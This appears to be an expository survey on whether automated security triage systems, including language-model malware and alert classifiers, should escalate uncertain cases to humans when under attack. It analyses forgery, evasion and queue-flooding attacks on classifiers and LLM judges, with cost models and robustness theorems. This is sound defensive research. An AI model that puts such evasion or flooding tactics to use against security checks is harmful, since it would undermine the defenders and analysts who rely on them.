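# Escalating to a human versus deciding outright in automated triage under attack

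## Three verdicts, their errors and three aims of an attacker

Automated triage uses software to sort security cases, either before a person reviews them or in place of human review. A case may be a finding from a vulnerability scanner, a request to a website, an alert from a monitoring system, a suspicious file or an email. Most cases are harmless, and analysts rarely have time for all of them. Some triage systems must return yes or no every time, while others can also return "inconclusive" and pass the case to a person. This third verdict seems sensible when a system is unsure, but its value is harder to judge when someone is tampering with the input. Tampering is often easy because the attacker frequently wrote the material that the system has to classify.

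Suppose a scanner requests a page of a web service without logging in, and the server sends back what looks like private customer data. If the data are real, the service has a serious hole. Fujiyama and Shamim (2026), in *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing*, studied a testing pipeline with a rule that searches the server's response for words associated with sensitive data. If the rule finds one, it marks the hole as "confirmed by observation". Operators may then use that label to order their queues or file bug reports. But the response comes from the server under test, and anyone who controls part of the response can insert such a word.

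The pipeline can confirm the finding, which means treating it as real without asking a person, or reject it, after which nobody looks at it again. It can also escalate the finding by handing it to an analyst as inconclusive, ideally with a note of the test that would settle the matter. A binary policy is a decision rule that allows only confirming or rejecting, while a ternary policy also allows escalating.

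Other systems name these verdicts differently. In *Escalate or Close* (Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen, 2026), a fast model "alerts" on a web request, "closes" it or escalates it, and the escalated request may go to a slower, more expensive program instead of a person. *TRIAGE-CPG* (Sava, Küchler and colleagues, 2026) has language models call a Windows program malicious, benign or suspicious, where "suspicious" means escalation. The paper also gives the basic argument for a third verdict. Clearing a malicious file is hard to undo because the file leaves the queue, while escalating a harmless file requires some extra analysis but the file can still be cleared afterwards.

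### Six outcomes and four measures

A case is either real or harmless, and it receives one of three verdicts, which makes six outcomes.

| | Confirm | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real case | Detection | Miss | Detection only if the reviewer gets it right |
| Harmless case | False confirmation | Correct rejection | Reviewer's time, and perhaps a reviewer's mistake |

Four measures follow from the table:

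- Strict sensitivity is the share of real cases that the system itself confirms.
- Sensitivity with escalation is the share of real cases that it confirms or escalates.
- The false confirmation rate is the share of harmless cases that it confirms.
- The escalation rate is the share of cases that it escalates, and it needs separate figures for real and for harmless cases.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 cases, 100 are real. A ternary policy escalates the 120 cases it finds hardest. A binary policy built on the same system must decide those 120 itself, and does so rather poorly.

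| Policy | Cases | Confirm | Reject | Escalate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 100 real | 80 | 20 | – |
| Binary | 900 harmless | 45 | 855 | – |
| Ternary | 100 real | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| Ternary | 900 harmless | 9 | 801 | 90 |

The binary policy has a strict sensitivity of 80% and a false confirmation rate of 5%. The ternary policy has a strict sensitivity of 65% and a false confirmation rate of 1%. It also escalates 10% of harmless cases and 30% of real ones, which brings its sensitivity with escalation to 95%.

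Whether the ternary or the binary policy is better depends on the reviewers. The binary policy detects 15 of the 30 hard real cases, so the ternary policy detects more only if the reviewers recognise more than 15. If they recognise 24, the ternary policy makes 89 detections in total. If they judge every case harmless, it makes 65, fewer than the binary policy's 80, and the organisation has also paid for 120 examinations. Similarly, the binary policy wrongly confirms 36 of the 90 hard harmless cases, so the ternary policy does better on these only if the reviewers wrongly confirm fewer than 36. How unsure a system should be before it escalates therefore depends on how serious each error is and how much each examination costs.

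This policy gives up some confirmations, but a ternary policy need not. Fujiyama and Shamim added an escalation verdict to a strict binary rule. The binary rule confirms a finding if a check succeeds on evidence that the attacker cannot write, or if at least two of the other checks succeed. The ternary version confirms the same findings, so its strict sensitivity is equal by construction. It escalates only findings that the binary rule would have left unconfirmed, namely those on which exactly one of the other checks succeeds.

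A policy that escalates everything scores 100% on sensitivity with escalation. Sava and colleagues therefore average this figure with the share of harmless files that the system clears, so that escalating everything scores 0.5, no better than chance. They tested models on 600 Windows programs, half of them malicious and none altered to attack the system. For the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro, counting escalations raises sensitivity from 60.3% to 96.7%, but the model clears only 33.3% of the harmless programs. By subtraction, it escalates about 46% of the harmless programs and 36% of the malicious ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro gains much less from escalation, going from 65.0% to 77.3%, but it clears 93.7% of the harmless programs. An analyst who compared only sensitivity with escalation would pick DeepSeek, which is the wrong model for a small team.

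### Forgery, evasion and flooding

Older work on attacks against learning systems sorted them by the kind of error they cause. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) puts attacks that raise the false negative rate, such as disguising malicious data as innocent, under "integrity". It puts attacks that raise the false positive rate, such as sending junk that sets off false alarms, under "availability". This division is too coarse for three verdicts, because the system can now mishandle a harmless case either by confirming it as malicious or by escalating it to an analyst. *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) already counts some false positives as attacks on integrity, such as when an impostor tricks a face recognition system into a match. Sorting attacks by the verdict the attacker wants seems cleaner.

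| Aim | Cases the attacker manipulates | Verdict the attacker wants | What a robust policy does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgery | Harmless | Confirm | Does not confirm them |
| Evasion | Real | Reject | Does not reject them |
| Flooding | Harmless | Escalate | Does not escalate them |

Forgery is the danger in the scanner example. An attacker who can fake a confirmed finding can also fake its priority, and so push a false problem ahead of a real one. Evasion, the more familiar aim, means editing a malicious request until it passes for an ordinary one. Flooding uses up the reviewers' time. Kisielewicz and colleagues point out that blatant attacks work poorly for this, because an operator can block them or limit their rate before they reach the triage system. Legitimate requests that look odd work better, because the operator cannot block them when real customers send them too.

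The attack success rate, the share of attacked cases that receive the verdict the attacker wants, therefore measures something different for each aim, and the meaning of "robust" changes too. Fujiyama and Shamim define robustness as one minus the share of attacked harmless findings that a policy confirms, which measures only resistance to forgery. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), who attacked AI judges of messages and emails in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, measure evasion, counting a success when a malicious case that the judge would otherwise have blocked goes through. They list flooding of the review queue as a separate goal, which they probe but do not pursue.

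Two absurd policies show that a policy can resist two of the aims and still fail against the third. A policy that escalates every case is perfectly robust against forgery and evasion, but an attacker can flood it without manipulating anything. A policy that rejects every case is immune to forgery and flooding but lets every real attack through. The third verdict, escalation, creates the review queue that an attacker can flood. A binary policy has no such queue, although its false confirmations can still waste responders' time.

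Forgery and flooding both start from a harmless case, and a forgery that fails may still end in an escalation. Suppose an attacker tampers with 100 harmless cases that the ternary policy in the invented batch used to reject, and the policy now escalates all of them. The forgery has failed completely, but the queue has grown from 120 cases to 220. Something close to this happened in Fujiyama and Shamim's experiment, where the original binary rule confirmed 97% of the attacked harmless findings, while their ternary policy confirmed none and escalated 97%. This is the best possible result against forgery, but it would also have been nearly the best possible result for an attacker who wanted to waste analysts' time.

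Evasion can also partly succeed. If an attacker wants a rejection but gets an escalation, the attack has failed as long as the reviewer recognises the case. But if the system would have confirmed the unaltered case, the attacker has still made a certain detection uncertain. Li and colleagues count a drop from "block" to "review" as a partial success for the attacker when the judge still reports high confidence. They reason that many deployments send only low-confidence verdicts to people. The worst outcome is a confident miss, in which the system calls a real case harmless with high stated confidence. A confidence threshold does not escalate such a case.

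### Why one escalation rate misleads

The invented ternary policy escalates 12% of all cases on a quiet day. Suppose the figure rises to 14%. Attackers may have disguised 20 real cases that the policy would otherwise have confirmed, and the policy escalated them instead of rejecting them. Strict sensitivity then falls from 65% to 45%, but sensitivity with escalation is still 95%, and all 20 cases go to an analyst. Alternatively, somebody may have pushed 20 harmless cases into the queue, and the extra work achieves nothing. The overall rate is 14% either way, so distinguishing the two attacks requires separate escalation rates for real and harmless cases. Those rates are 50% and 10% on the day of the evasion attempt, and 30% and about 12% on the day of the flood.

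So a rise in escalation among attacked real cases can be an improvement if they would otherwise have been rejected, while a rise among harmless cases is always undesirable. Clean and attacked inputs also need separate figures. Fujiyama and Shamim report that their ternary policy escalates none of the clean harmless findings, and they conclude that it takes up analysts' attention only during an attack. That holds for harmless findings, but with no attack under way, the same policy escalated 82% of 39 findings that the pipeline had labelled real, confirming the other 18% and missing none. An organisation whose scanner finds many real vulnerabilities would therefore have a busy queue even when nobody is attacking.

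### When real cases are rare

In the invented batch one case in ten is real, which is generous. In live traffic real attacks are often far rarer, and then even a low escalation rate on harmless cases fills most of the queue. Write *b* for the base rate, the share of all cases that are real, *r* for the escalation rate on real cases and *h* for the escalation rate on harmless ones. Bayes' theorem gives

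share of the queue that is real = *b·r* / (*b·r* + (1 − *b*)·*h*).

When *b* is tiny, the term with *h* swamps the rest, more or less regardless of *r*.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about alarms, and it applies equally to escalations. He imagined a small computer installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records, so only 2 records in 100,000 relate to an intrusion. Even if the detector caught every one of those and raised a false alarm on just 1 harmless record in 100,000, about a third of its alarms would be false. With 100 false alarms a day and two real intrusions, about 2% of alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected, without having measured it, that nobody would bother to respond by then. His arithmetic still applies. *Base-Rate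 Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most learning-based detectors still had false alarm rates of around 1 in 100, with rare exceptions reaching 1 in 1,000.

The effect also makes figures from balanced test sets misleading. In the study by Sava and colleagues, 84.1% of the programs in Gemini 3.1 Pro's queue were malicious, but so were half of all the programs in the test. The model escalated about 12.3% of the malicious programs and 2.3% of the harmless ones. If only one program in a hundred were malicious, the formula would put the malicious share of the queue at about 5%. A model's stated probabilities fall in the same way. Kisielewicz and colleagues calculate that a score of 0.9, from a model calibrated on equal amounts of attack and harmless traffic, corresponds to a probability of about 0.9% when one request in a thousand is an attack.

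For this reason they set a benign budget, the share of harmless traffic that the system may escalate, instead of using a fixed probability threshold. They use budgets of 5%, 1% and 0.1%, and measure how many attacks reach the slower examination within each. On a site with a million requests a day, a thousand of them attacks, a 5% budget allows 49,950 harmless requests into the queue. Even if the system escalated every attack, attacks would make up less than 2% of the queue. At 0.1%, attacks could make up about half of it, but the system has far less room for error in picking them out. An attacker who raised the escalation rate on harmless traffic by one percentage point would add 9,990 requests to the queue, about ten times the day's attacks, whether or not anyone was free to examine them.

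## What theory says an escalation option can buy

A benign budget limits how many harmless cases a system may escalate, but it does not determine which cases should go to a reviewer. The standard way to choose them comes from early work on machines that read printed characters, which could either guess at a worn letter or decline to decide. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, fixed a loss for each kind of outcome in advance and chose the decision with the lowest expected loss. He also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rate of undecided characters, which resembles a benign budget. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution for any set of losses.

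This literature calls the undecided outcome a "reject". In triage terms it is an escalation.

### The price of each error

Suppose that a miss costs *M*, a false confirmation costs *F* and a review costs *R*. Correct verdicts cost nothing, and for the moment reviewers never make mistakes. If *p* is the probability that a case is real, the verdicts have these expected costs:

- Reject: *p·M*
- Confirm: (1 − *p*)·*F*
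- Escalate: *R*

Rejecting has a lower expected loss than escalating when *p* < *R*/*M*, and confirming has a lower expected loss than escalating when *p* > 1 − *R*/*F*. The system should escalate when *p* is between these thresholds. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the same thresholds as a special case of a more general rule. If *R* is greater than *M·F*/(*M* + *F*), escalating is never the best choice, however unsure the system is.

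If *M* = 100, *F* = 10 and *R* = 1, the system should reject a case when the probability that it is real is below 0.01, confirm it when the probability is above 0.9, and escalate it otherwise. A case that is 85% likely to be real still goes to a reviewer, because confirming it would cost 1.5 on average and a review costs 1. A binary policy with the same costs switches from rejecting to confirming at *F*/(*M* + *F*), or about 0.09. Escalation saves the most at that point, because either verdict has an expected cost of about 9.1.

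The thresholds also determine how many cases reviewers must examine to prevent one error. At the lower edge of the band, one case in a hundred is real, so reviewers examine a hundred cases to prevent one miss. At the upper edge, they examine ten to prevent one false confirmation. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave a general relation for calculating the error rate from how the rate of undecided cases changes with the threshold. Roughly, this works because every case at the edge of the band has a known chance of error.

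Hu's general rule can account for reviewer mistakes because it can assign a higher loss to escalating a real case than to escalating a harmless one. Suppose reviewers miss one real case in ten but never confirm a harmless one. The average loss from escalating a real case is then 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 11. The lower threshold rises only from 0.010 to 0.011, but the upper one falls from 0.9 to 0.45. If a case is more likely real than not, it is now better to confirm it outright than to risk a reviewer missing it.

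All of this depends on *p* being the correct probability in live traffic. In Kisielewicz and colleagues' example, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.9%, which is just below the lower threshold, so the rule would reject that request. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed separate thresholds for each class. That paper dealt with ordinary estimation errors in satellite-style images, whereas an attacker produces errors on purpose and puts them where they do most damage. If an attacker disguises a case that is 95% likely to be real so that the system estimates 0.5%, the system rejects it at an expected cost of 95, when a review would have cost 1.

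### An attacker who can move the score

Chow's rule does not account for an attacker. The simplest way to add one is to assume a limit on how far the attacker can move a case's score. The illustration below uses invented numbers and an attacker much simpler than a real one.

Let *b* now be the highest score of any clean harmless case and *a* the lowest score of any clean real case. An attacker can raise or lower a score by up to *d*. The defender wants to reject no attacked real case, confirm no attacked harmless case and, ideally, escalate no clean case.

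An escalation option halves the gap between *a* and *b* that the defender needs. A ternary policy rejects cases below a lower threshold, confirms those above an upper one and escalates the rest. The lower threshold must be above *b*, so that the system rejects every clean harmless case, and no higher than *a* − *d*, because an attacker can push a real case down that far. Both are possible only if *a* − *b* > *d*. The upper threshold must be below *a* and no lower than *b* + *d*, which leads to the same condition. A binary policy has only one threshold, which must be above *b* + *d* and no higher than *a* − *d*, so it requires *a* − *b* > 2*d*.

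With *b* = 0.3, *a* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.3, the gap is 0.4. That is enough for a ternary policy, which needs more than 0.3, but too small for a binary one, which needs more than 0.6.

| Case | Possible scores | Binary, threshold 0.5 | Ternary, thresholds 0.35 and 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean harmless | 0.3 or less | Reject | Reject |
| Clean real | 0.7 or more | Confirm | Confirm |
| Harmless, pushed up | Up to 0.6 | Confirm, if the score passes 0.5 | Reject or escalate |
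| Real, pushed down | Down to 0.4 | Reject, if the score falls below 0.5 | Confirm or escalate |

The ternary policy escalates no clean cases. Moving the binary policy's threshold to 0.65 would stop every forgery, and moving it to 0.4 would stop every evasion, but no threshold stops both. An attacker can give a harmless case and a real case the same score of 0.5. A binary policy has to treat them alike and gets one wrong, whereas a ternary policy can escalate both.

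This also shows why an attacker can still flood the queue. The policy cannot tell the harmless case at 0.5 from the real one, so if it escalates the real one, it must escalate the harmless one too. An attacker who only wants to fill the queue can do so with a smaller push, from 0.3 to 0.35. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 would still prevent both wrong verdicts and would force the attacker to push a little harder, but no thresholds stop flooding unless the gap exceeds 2*d*, and then a binary policy would also be safe. So in this model, whenever the policy needs the third verdict to prevent wrong verdicts, an attacker can flood the queue.

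If the gap is smaller than *d*, the defender may have to escalate cases even when there is no attack. For example, if *b* = 0.45, *a* = 0.55 and *d* is still 0.3, the policy must escalate every case that scores from 0.25 to 0.75 to avoid both wrong verdicts. This includes every clean case in that range, and the number of those depends on the traffic.

Whether real systems have such a gap has to be measured. Among a million harmless requests, a few will look very odd, so a strict maximum like *b* may be close to the top of the scale. Defenders can instead set thresholds from samples of clean traffic, as conformal methods do, and accept that some clean cases fall in the band. They can also widen the gap by requiring corroborating evidence that the attacker cannot write. The limit *d* is at least as doubtful. If one inserted sentence can lower a model's score from 0.9 to 0.1, then *d* is at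 least 0.8. On a scale from 0 to 1, no binary policy can be safe against a shift that large, and a ternary policy can be safe only if clean cases score close to 0 or 1.

### Detecting altered inputs and classifying them

The factor of two in the illustration also appears in a much more general result about adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets them wrong. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that, if computing time is ignored, detecting such inputs and declining to classify them is as hard as classifying them correctly, up to a factor of two in the size of the alteration. Many researchers had assumed that detection would be easier.

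Tramèr's detector is a classifier that may also abstain. It is robust at distance *d* if it labels the clean input correctly and, for every altered version within distance *d*, either gives the right label or abstains. Tramèr turns any such detector into a classifier that cannot abstain and withstands alterations of up to *d*/2. The classifier runs the detector and outputs its label if it gives one. If the detector abstains, the classifier searches all inputs within *d*/2 of the one it received for one on which the detector does not abstain, and outputs the detector's label for that input.

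If an attacker has moved a clean input by at most *d*/2, the search will find an input that the detector labels, because the clean input is itself within *d*/2 of the altered one. Any input the search finds is within *d*/2 of the altered input, and therefore within *d* of the clean one. The detector is robust at that distance and did not abstain, so its label must be correct. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Similarly, with the gap of 0.4 in the illustration, a ternary policy withstands any push below 0.4 and a binary policy any push below 0.2.

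The most important caveat is that, for a neural network, the search means solving an optimisation problem that is intractable in general, so nobody could run the resulting classifier on live traffic. A ternary policy might therefore do better in practice than any usable binary policy. Tramèr accepts this but doubts that the extra computation explains much. His construction needs no more training data than the original detector, and the evidence he cites suggests that lack of data limits robust classifiers more than lack of computing power does. He recommends using the result mainly to check whether a claimed detector is plausible.

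The proof also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, meaning a detour is never shorter than the direct route. The size of a sticker placed on an image, for example, does not qualify. The converse result, from a classifier robust at *d*/2 to a detector robust at *d*, has further limitations. The constructed detector abstains whenever some input within *d*/2 would get a different label, so it can abstain on clean inputs. The proof of the converse also uses a point halfway between the clean and the altered input, which exists for images under the usual distances but may not exist for web requests. An attacker who may rewrite a request in any way that keeps it working also has no obvious distance limit. Because of these limitations, the theorem is only a guide to what to expect in triage.

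When Tramèr applied his check to 14 published detectors for images, the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One detector's reported accuracy of 75% under attack implied a classifier with 75% accuracy against changes to the image half as large, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The usual reason was that the original tests used fixed attacks that were not designed to fool the detector. The same mistake is easy to make with any system that escalates suspicious inputs.

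Tramèr concludes that an option to abstain helps robustness little, if at all, which seems too pessimistic for triage. A factor of two is decisive when the gap lies between *d* and 2*d*. His analysis also stops when the detector abstains, whereas a reviewer can then run another test or call the customer to get evidence that was not available to the classifier.

The conclusion also depends on what attackers can do. *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who can move an input's internal representation in a neural network as far as they like, but only in a random direction. A classifier that must always answer is bound to fail against this attacker, because at least one class covers no more than about half of the surrounding space, and a long enough random push takes nearly any member of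 that class out of it about half the time. A classifier that can abstain can answer only when the representation is close to a known example, and in a space with many dimensions, a random push almost never ends near an example of the wrong class.

This does not contradict Tramèr's result, because the attacker here has no distance limit to halve. In this setting, the classifier needs the option to answer "don't know", although the attacker could also force that answer on nearly any input. A stricter definition of "close" makes the classifier safer but also makes it abstain more often on clean inputs.

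### The loss on clean inputs

Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining*, proved that this kind of trade-off holds whichever cases the classifier abstains on. They keep the boundary between the two classes fixed and define two errors. The nominal error is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on. The adversarial error is the share of altered inputs that it gets wrong without abstaining.

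The proof is that enlarging the region in which the classifier abstains raises the nominal error and lowers the adversarial error. Clean inputs in the added region that the classifier used to label correctly become abstentions and now count as errors, so the nominal error rises by their share. Clean inputs there that it used to mislabel already counted as errors, so they make no difference. Altered inputs there that it used to mislabel no longer count as errors, so the adversarial error falls by their share.

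The nominal error rises only if some clean inputs fall in the added region, so the theorem's strict trade-off does not apply when that region contains none. In the illustration, no clean case scored between 0.35 and 0.65, which is why the ternary policy gained robustness without escalating any clean cases. The trade-off also depends partly on how the errors are defined, because the nominal error counts an escalation as being as bad as a wrong verdict. With the costs used earlier, that equates a review costing 1 with a miss costing 100. The paper acknowledges that other definitions are possible, and that the loss consists of extra abstentions, with no increase in misclassified clean inputs.

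The proof assumes nothing about how the attacker works, but it compares the two regions against the same set of altered inputs. A real attacker would notice the wider band and try to alter inputs so that they land beyond it. Widening the band can never help such an attacker get a wrong verdict, but it may not hinder them either.

For inputs that are single numbers, Al Makdah and colleagues also ask where to place the band to minimise adversarial error while keeping nominal error under a fixed limit. At the best placement, nominal error is at the limit, and widening the band slightly at any edge reduces adversarial error by the same amount per unit of added nominal error. An operator with a limit on how many harmless cases can be escalated could likewise move whichever threshold currently stops more attacks per harmless case escalated.

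Laidlaw and Feizi (2019), in *Playing it Safe*, had earlier combined two similar errors into one quantity to minimise:

total error = natural error + *λ* · adversarial error.

Natural error again includes abstentions on clean inputs. Adversarial error is the share of inputs that an attacker could alter, within a fixed distance, so that the classifier gives a wrong label without abstaining. The weight *λ* is how bad a successful attack is relative to a failure on a clean input. Suppose one policy has a natural error of 5% and an adversarial error of 30%, while a more cautious policy has 12% and 10%. The cautious policy's natural error is 7 points higher and its adversarial error is 20 points lower, so it is better when *λ* exceeds 7/20, or 0.35. Escalating everything makes sense only when *λ* is very large.

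Laidlaw and Feizi's simplest policy abstains on every input within some distance *g* of the boundary between the classes. A clean input then causes a natural error if it is within *g* of the boundary or on the wrong side of it. Attackers who can move inputs by up to *d* can succeed only against those within *d* − *g* of the boundary or on its wrong side. In the illustration, the boundary is at 0.5 and every clean case is at least 0.2 away, so setting *g* = 0.15 gives thresholds of 0.35 and 0.65. Since *d* − *g* is also 0.15, both errors are zero. In their experiments with image classifiers on small photographs, a narrow band reduced adversarial error by more than it raised natural error, but the classifier still abstained on some clean pictures.

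### Charging for escalations under attack

Tramèr, Al Makdah and colleagues, and Laidlaw and Feizi all assign no cost to abstaining on an attacked input. This makes sense if the only danger is a wrong verdict, but it ignores flooding. By these measures, an attacker who pushes 1,000 harmless cases into the escalation band has achieved nothing. At *R* = 1, reviewing those cases would cost 1,000, as much as ten misses.

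Kato, Cui and Fukuhara (2020), in *ATRO*, give their classifier a penalty of 1 for a wrong label and a fixed penalty *c*, less than one half, for abstaining. They train it against the worst alteration within a given distance, by an attacker who knows the model and can target both the label and the decision to abstain. The defender therefore still incurs the penalty *c* when an attacker can only force an abstention. The upper limit on *c* is the earlier condition for a review to be worthwhile, with a penalty of 1 for both errors.

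Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023), in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, argued that the penalty for abstaining should depend on how much the attacker changed the input. A classifier should handle tiny alterations, so abstaining on them should carry a high penalty. For large alterations, abstaining may be the best option, so the penalty should fall, or at least not rise, as the alteration grows. One of their two penalties is a step, equal to 1 up to a chosen fraction of the attacker's limit *d* and 0 beyond it. The other is a ramp, (1 − *r*/*d*)<sup>*t*</sup>, where *r* is the size of the alteration and *t* sets how fast the penalty falls. The classifier's loss on each input is the worst the attacker can inflict, through either a wrong label or a penalized abstention.

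They then ask when abstaining reduces this loss. Suppose every clean input lies on the correct side of the boundary and at least ¾*d* away from it, and the classifier abstains within ¼*d* of the boundary. An alteration of up to ½*d* leaves an input outside the band, so the classifier labels it correctly. A larger alteration can move the input into the band but not past it. The loss is therefore zero if the step charge ends at or before ½*d*. Without the option to abstain, every input within *d* of the boundary would be vulnerable.

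The thresholds in the illustration look worse under this measure than they did before. A push of 0.05, a sixth of the attacker's maximum, moves a harmless case from 0.3 into the band that starts at 0.35. A ramp with *t* = 1 would give this a penalty of 0.83. Moving the thresholds to 0.4 and 0.6 doubles the push needed and lowers the penalty to 0.67, with no new wrong verdicts. When abstaining carries no penalty, the two bands score the same.

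Counting abstentions as successes can hide how easily an attacker can force them. Chen and colleagues tested CCAT, an older image-recognition method, on handwritten digits. It abstained on only 1.82% of clean images and kept 75.5% accuracy under attack when abstentions counted as successes. Yet for 99.3% of the images, they could force an abstention with an alteration one twentieth of the permitted size. In triage terms, the system rarely escalated clean inputs but had almost no resistance to flooding. Their own method did better, but its loss on small photographs was still about 0.43, against 0.50 for the best earlier method, even with no penalty for abstaining on altered images.

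| Work | What the attacker may do | Escalating a clean case | Escalating an attacked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow | No attacker | Fixed cost | Not considered |
| Tramèr | Any change within a fixed distance | Counts as an error | Free |
| Balcan and colleagues | A push of any length in a random direction | Tracked as a separate rate | Free |
| Al Makdah and colleagues | Any change, but the same one for every band | Counts as an error | Free |
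| Laidlaw and Feizi | Any change within a fixed distance | Counts as an error | Free |
| Kato and colleagues | Any change within a fixed distance | Fixed cost | The same fixed cost |
| Chen and colleagues | Any change within a fixed distance | Full loss | Falls as the change grows |

The stratified charge fits triage only partly. It usefully penalises policies that are easy to flood, but it can be zero for a request the attacker has completely rewritten, even though an analyst may spend the same ten minutes on it as on a request with one changed character. If large changes are as easy to make as small ones, a fixed charge per escalation is probably more accurate, but only while reviewers have time to spare. Once the queue is full, one more harmless escalation can mean that nobody examines a real case, and the appropriate charge may then be closer to *M* than to *R*.

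## How often triage systems escalate when nobody attacks them

How quickly a review queue fills depends first on how many cases a system escalates on an ordinary day. Without that figure, an escalation rate measured during an attack is hard to interpret. A rate of 13% would be about eight times the normal rate for one of the three systems below, roughly normal for another, and a third of the normal rate for one language model in the third. All three analyse software, and none of the tests used inputs altered to mislead them.

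### Which programs a language model escalates

Sava and colleagues turn a Windows program back into readable code and show a language model a small part of it. A fixed formula chooses the first functions, and the model may then read up to 30 more. The best-scoring model read about 40 functions per program, out of about 1,000 on average. The model should answer "suspicious" when what it has read supports neither "malicious" nor "benign", so a "suspicious" verdict partly reflects how little it has read.

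Each model gets two scores. The triage reading is the average, introduced earlier, of sensitivity with escalation and the share of harmless programs cleared. The strict reading treats only "malicious" as an alarm, so escalating a malicious program is a miss and escalating a harmless one is fine. The two scores therefore differ only because of escalations:

triage score − strict score = ½ · (escalation rate on malicious programs − escalation rate on harmless programs).

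Escalating improves a model's score only if the model escalates malicious programs more often than harmless ones. The table makes this comparison for four of the eight models, using the published size and make-up of their queues. The last column assumes that the escalation rates for malicious and harmless programs stay the same when malware is rare.

| Model | Malicious programs escalated | Harmless programs escalated | Change from strict to triage score | All programs escalated, 50% malicious | All programs escalated, 1% malicious |
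|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 21.0% | 3.0% | +9.0 points | 12.0% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.3% | 2.3% | +5.0 points | 7.3% | 2.4% |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7% | 13.7% | +3.5 points | 17.2% | 13.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.3% | 45.7% | −4.7 points | 41.0% | 45.6% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the highest score on both readings, 0.805 and 0.855, and depends on escalation less than Gemini 3.5 Flash does. DeepSeek V4 Pro falls from about 0.70 to 0.65. Only 44.3% of the programs in its queue were malicious, so an analyst would have found malware more often by picking programs at random from the whole test set.

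How much a model escalates also depends on the evidence it gets. For 200 other programs, Sava and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only the file's metadata, such as headers and lists of imported functions, and none of its code. The model called one of the 100 malicious programs malicious and escalated the other 99, along with 46 of the 100 harmless ones. Its strict score was 0.505, about the same as guessing, but its triage score was 0.770, so nearly all of its apparent skill came from escalating.

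Half of the test set is malware, which distorts both the overall escalation rate and the make-up of the queue. If only 1% were malware, Gemini 3.1 Pro's escalation rate would fall by two thirds, while DeepSeek's would rise slightly.

The test programs probably make escalation look rarer than it would be in practice. Sava and colleagues took their labels from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus engines. They called a program harmless if no engine flagged it and malicious if at least ten did, and they left out programs flagged by one to nine engines. A model would plausibly escalate those disputed programs most often.

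A "harmless" label can also be wrong, in which case escalation may be the right response. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examined snapshots of computer memory and found that, in one set, all 15 snapshots labelled harmless showed signs that an analyst would normally follow up. They averaged 11.7 suspected code injections, slightly more than the infected snapshots' average of 10.9.

Many of the escalated Windows programs are wrapped by packers, protectors or installers, which hide a program's real code until it runs. Wrapped programs made up 31% of the test set but, averaged over the eight models, 61% of the escalated malware. Harmless software uses the same wrappers about as often, so a wrapper alone does not show whether a program is malicious. Sava and colleagues suggest unpacking or running such programs, which would give the next reviewer evidence that the model did not have.

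In another test, a second model reviewed the first model's queue. Gemini 3.5 Flash cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's queue from 44 programs to 35. By calculation from the published scores, it cleared five harmless programs but also two malicious ones. Gemma 4 26B cut GLM 5.2's queue from 103 programs to 25 and cleared only one malicious program, but the scores imply that it also called about 35 of the 41 harmless programs in that queue malicious. That queue shrank mostly because Gemma more readily confirmed programs as malicious, rightly or wrongly.

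### When a rule decides what is uncertain

The language models in that study decide when to escalate, but *VULNSAGE* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule. Its system, VulnSAGE, sorts warnings from static analysis tools, which scan source code for defects without running it and raise many false alarms.

A language model reads the relevant code and proposes either that the warning is real or that it is false. It must also state the facts behind its proposal and cite the program relations that each fact assumes, for example that a function receives a particular object. An admission check then looks up every cited relation in a graph of the program. A fact counts only if all its citations hold, at least one of them describes a substantive connection, and one leads to the code in the warning. If no fact passes, the model can correct its citations once, without changing its proposal. If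 that fails too, the verdict is "uncertain", however confident the model is.

On 187 labelled warnings from four test sets, VulnSAGE confirmed 85 of 90 real defects and rejected 89 of 97 false alarms. It decided at least 96% of the warnings in each set and left three uncertain overall, or 1.6%. Two of these were false alarms and one was a real defect, so counting these escalations as detections raises sensitivity only from 94.4% to 95.6%. With three cases, the underlying escalation rate could plausibly be from about 0.3% to 5%.

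An experiment on 48 warnings about libtiff, an image-processing library, may look like evidence for the third verdict. Chen, Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn. One variant bypassed the admission check. Another left out the initial selection of relevant code, although the model could still request code as it went along.

| Version | Real defects confirmed | Real defects rejected | False alarms confirmed | False alarms rejected | Uncertain |
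|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 4 | 1 | 4 | 38 | 1 |
| Without admission check | 5 | 0 | 14 | 29 | 0 |
| Without initial code selection | 4 | 0 | 16 | 25 | 3 |

Without the admission check, the system no longer gave uncertain verdicts, and it confirmed 14 false alarms instead of 4. The complete system had marked only one false alarm as uncertain, so losing that verdict can explain at most one of the ten extra confirmations. The complete system had correctly rejected at least nine of the ten.

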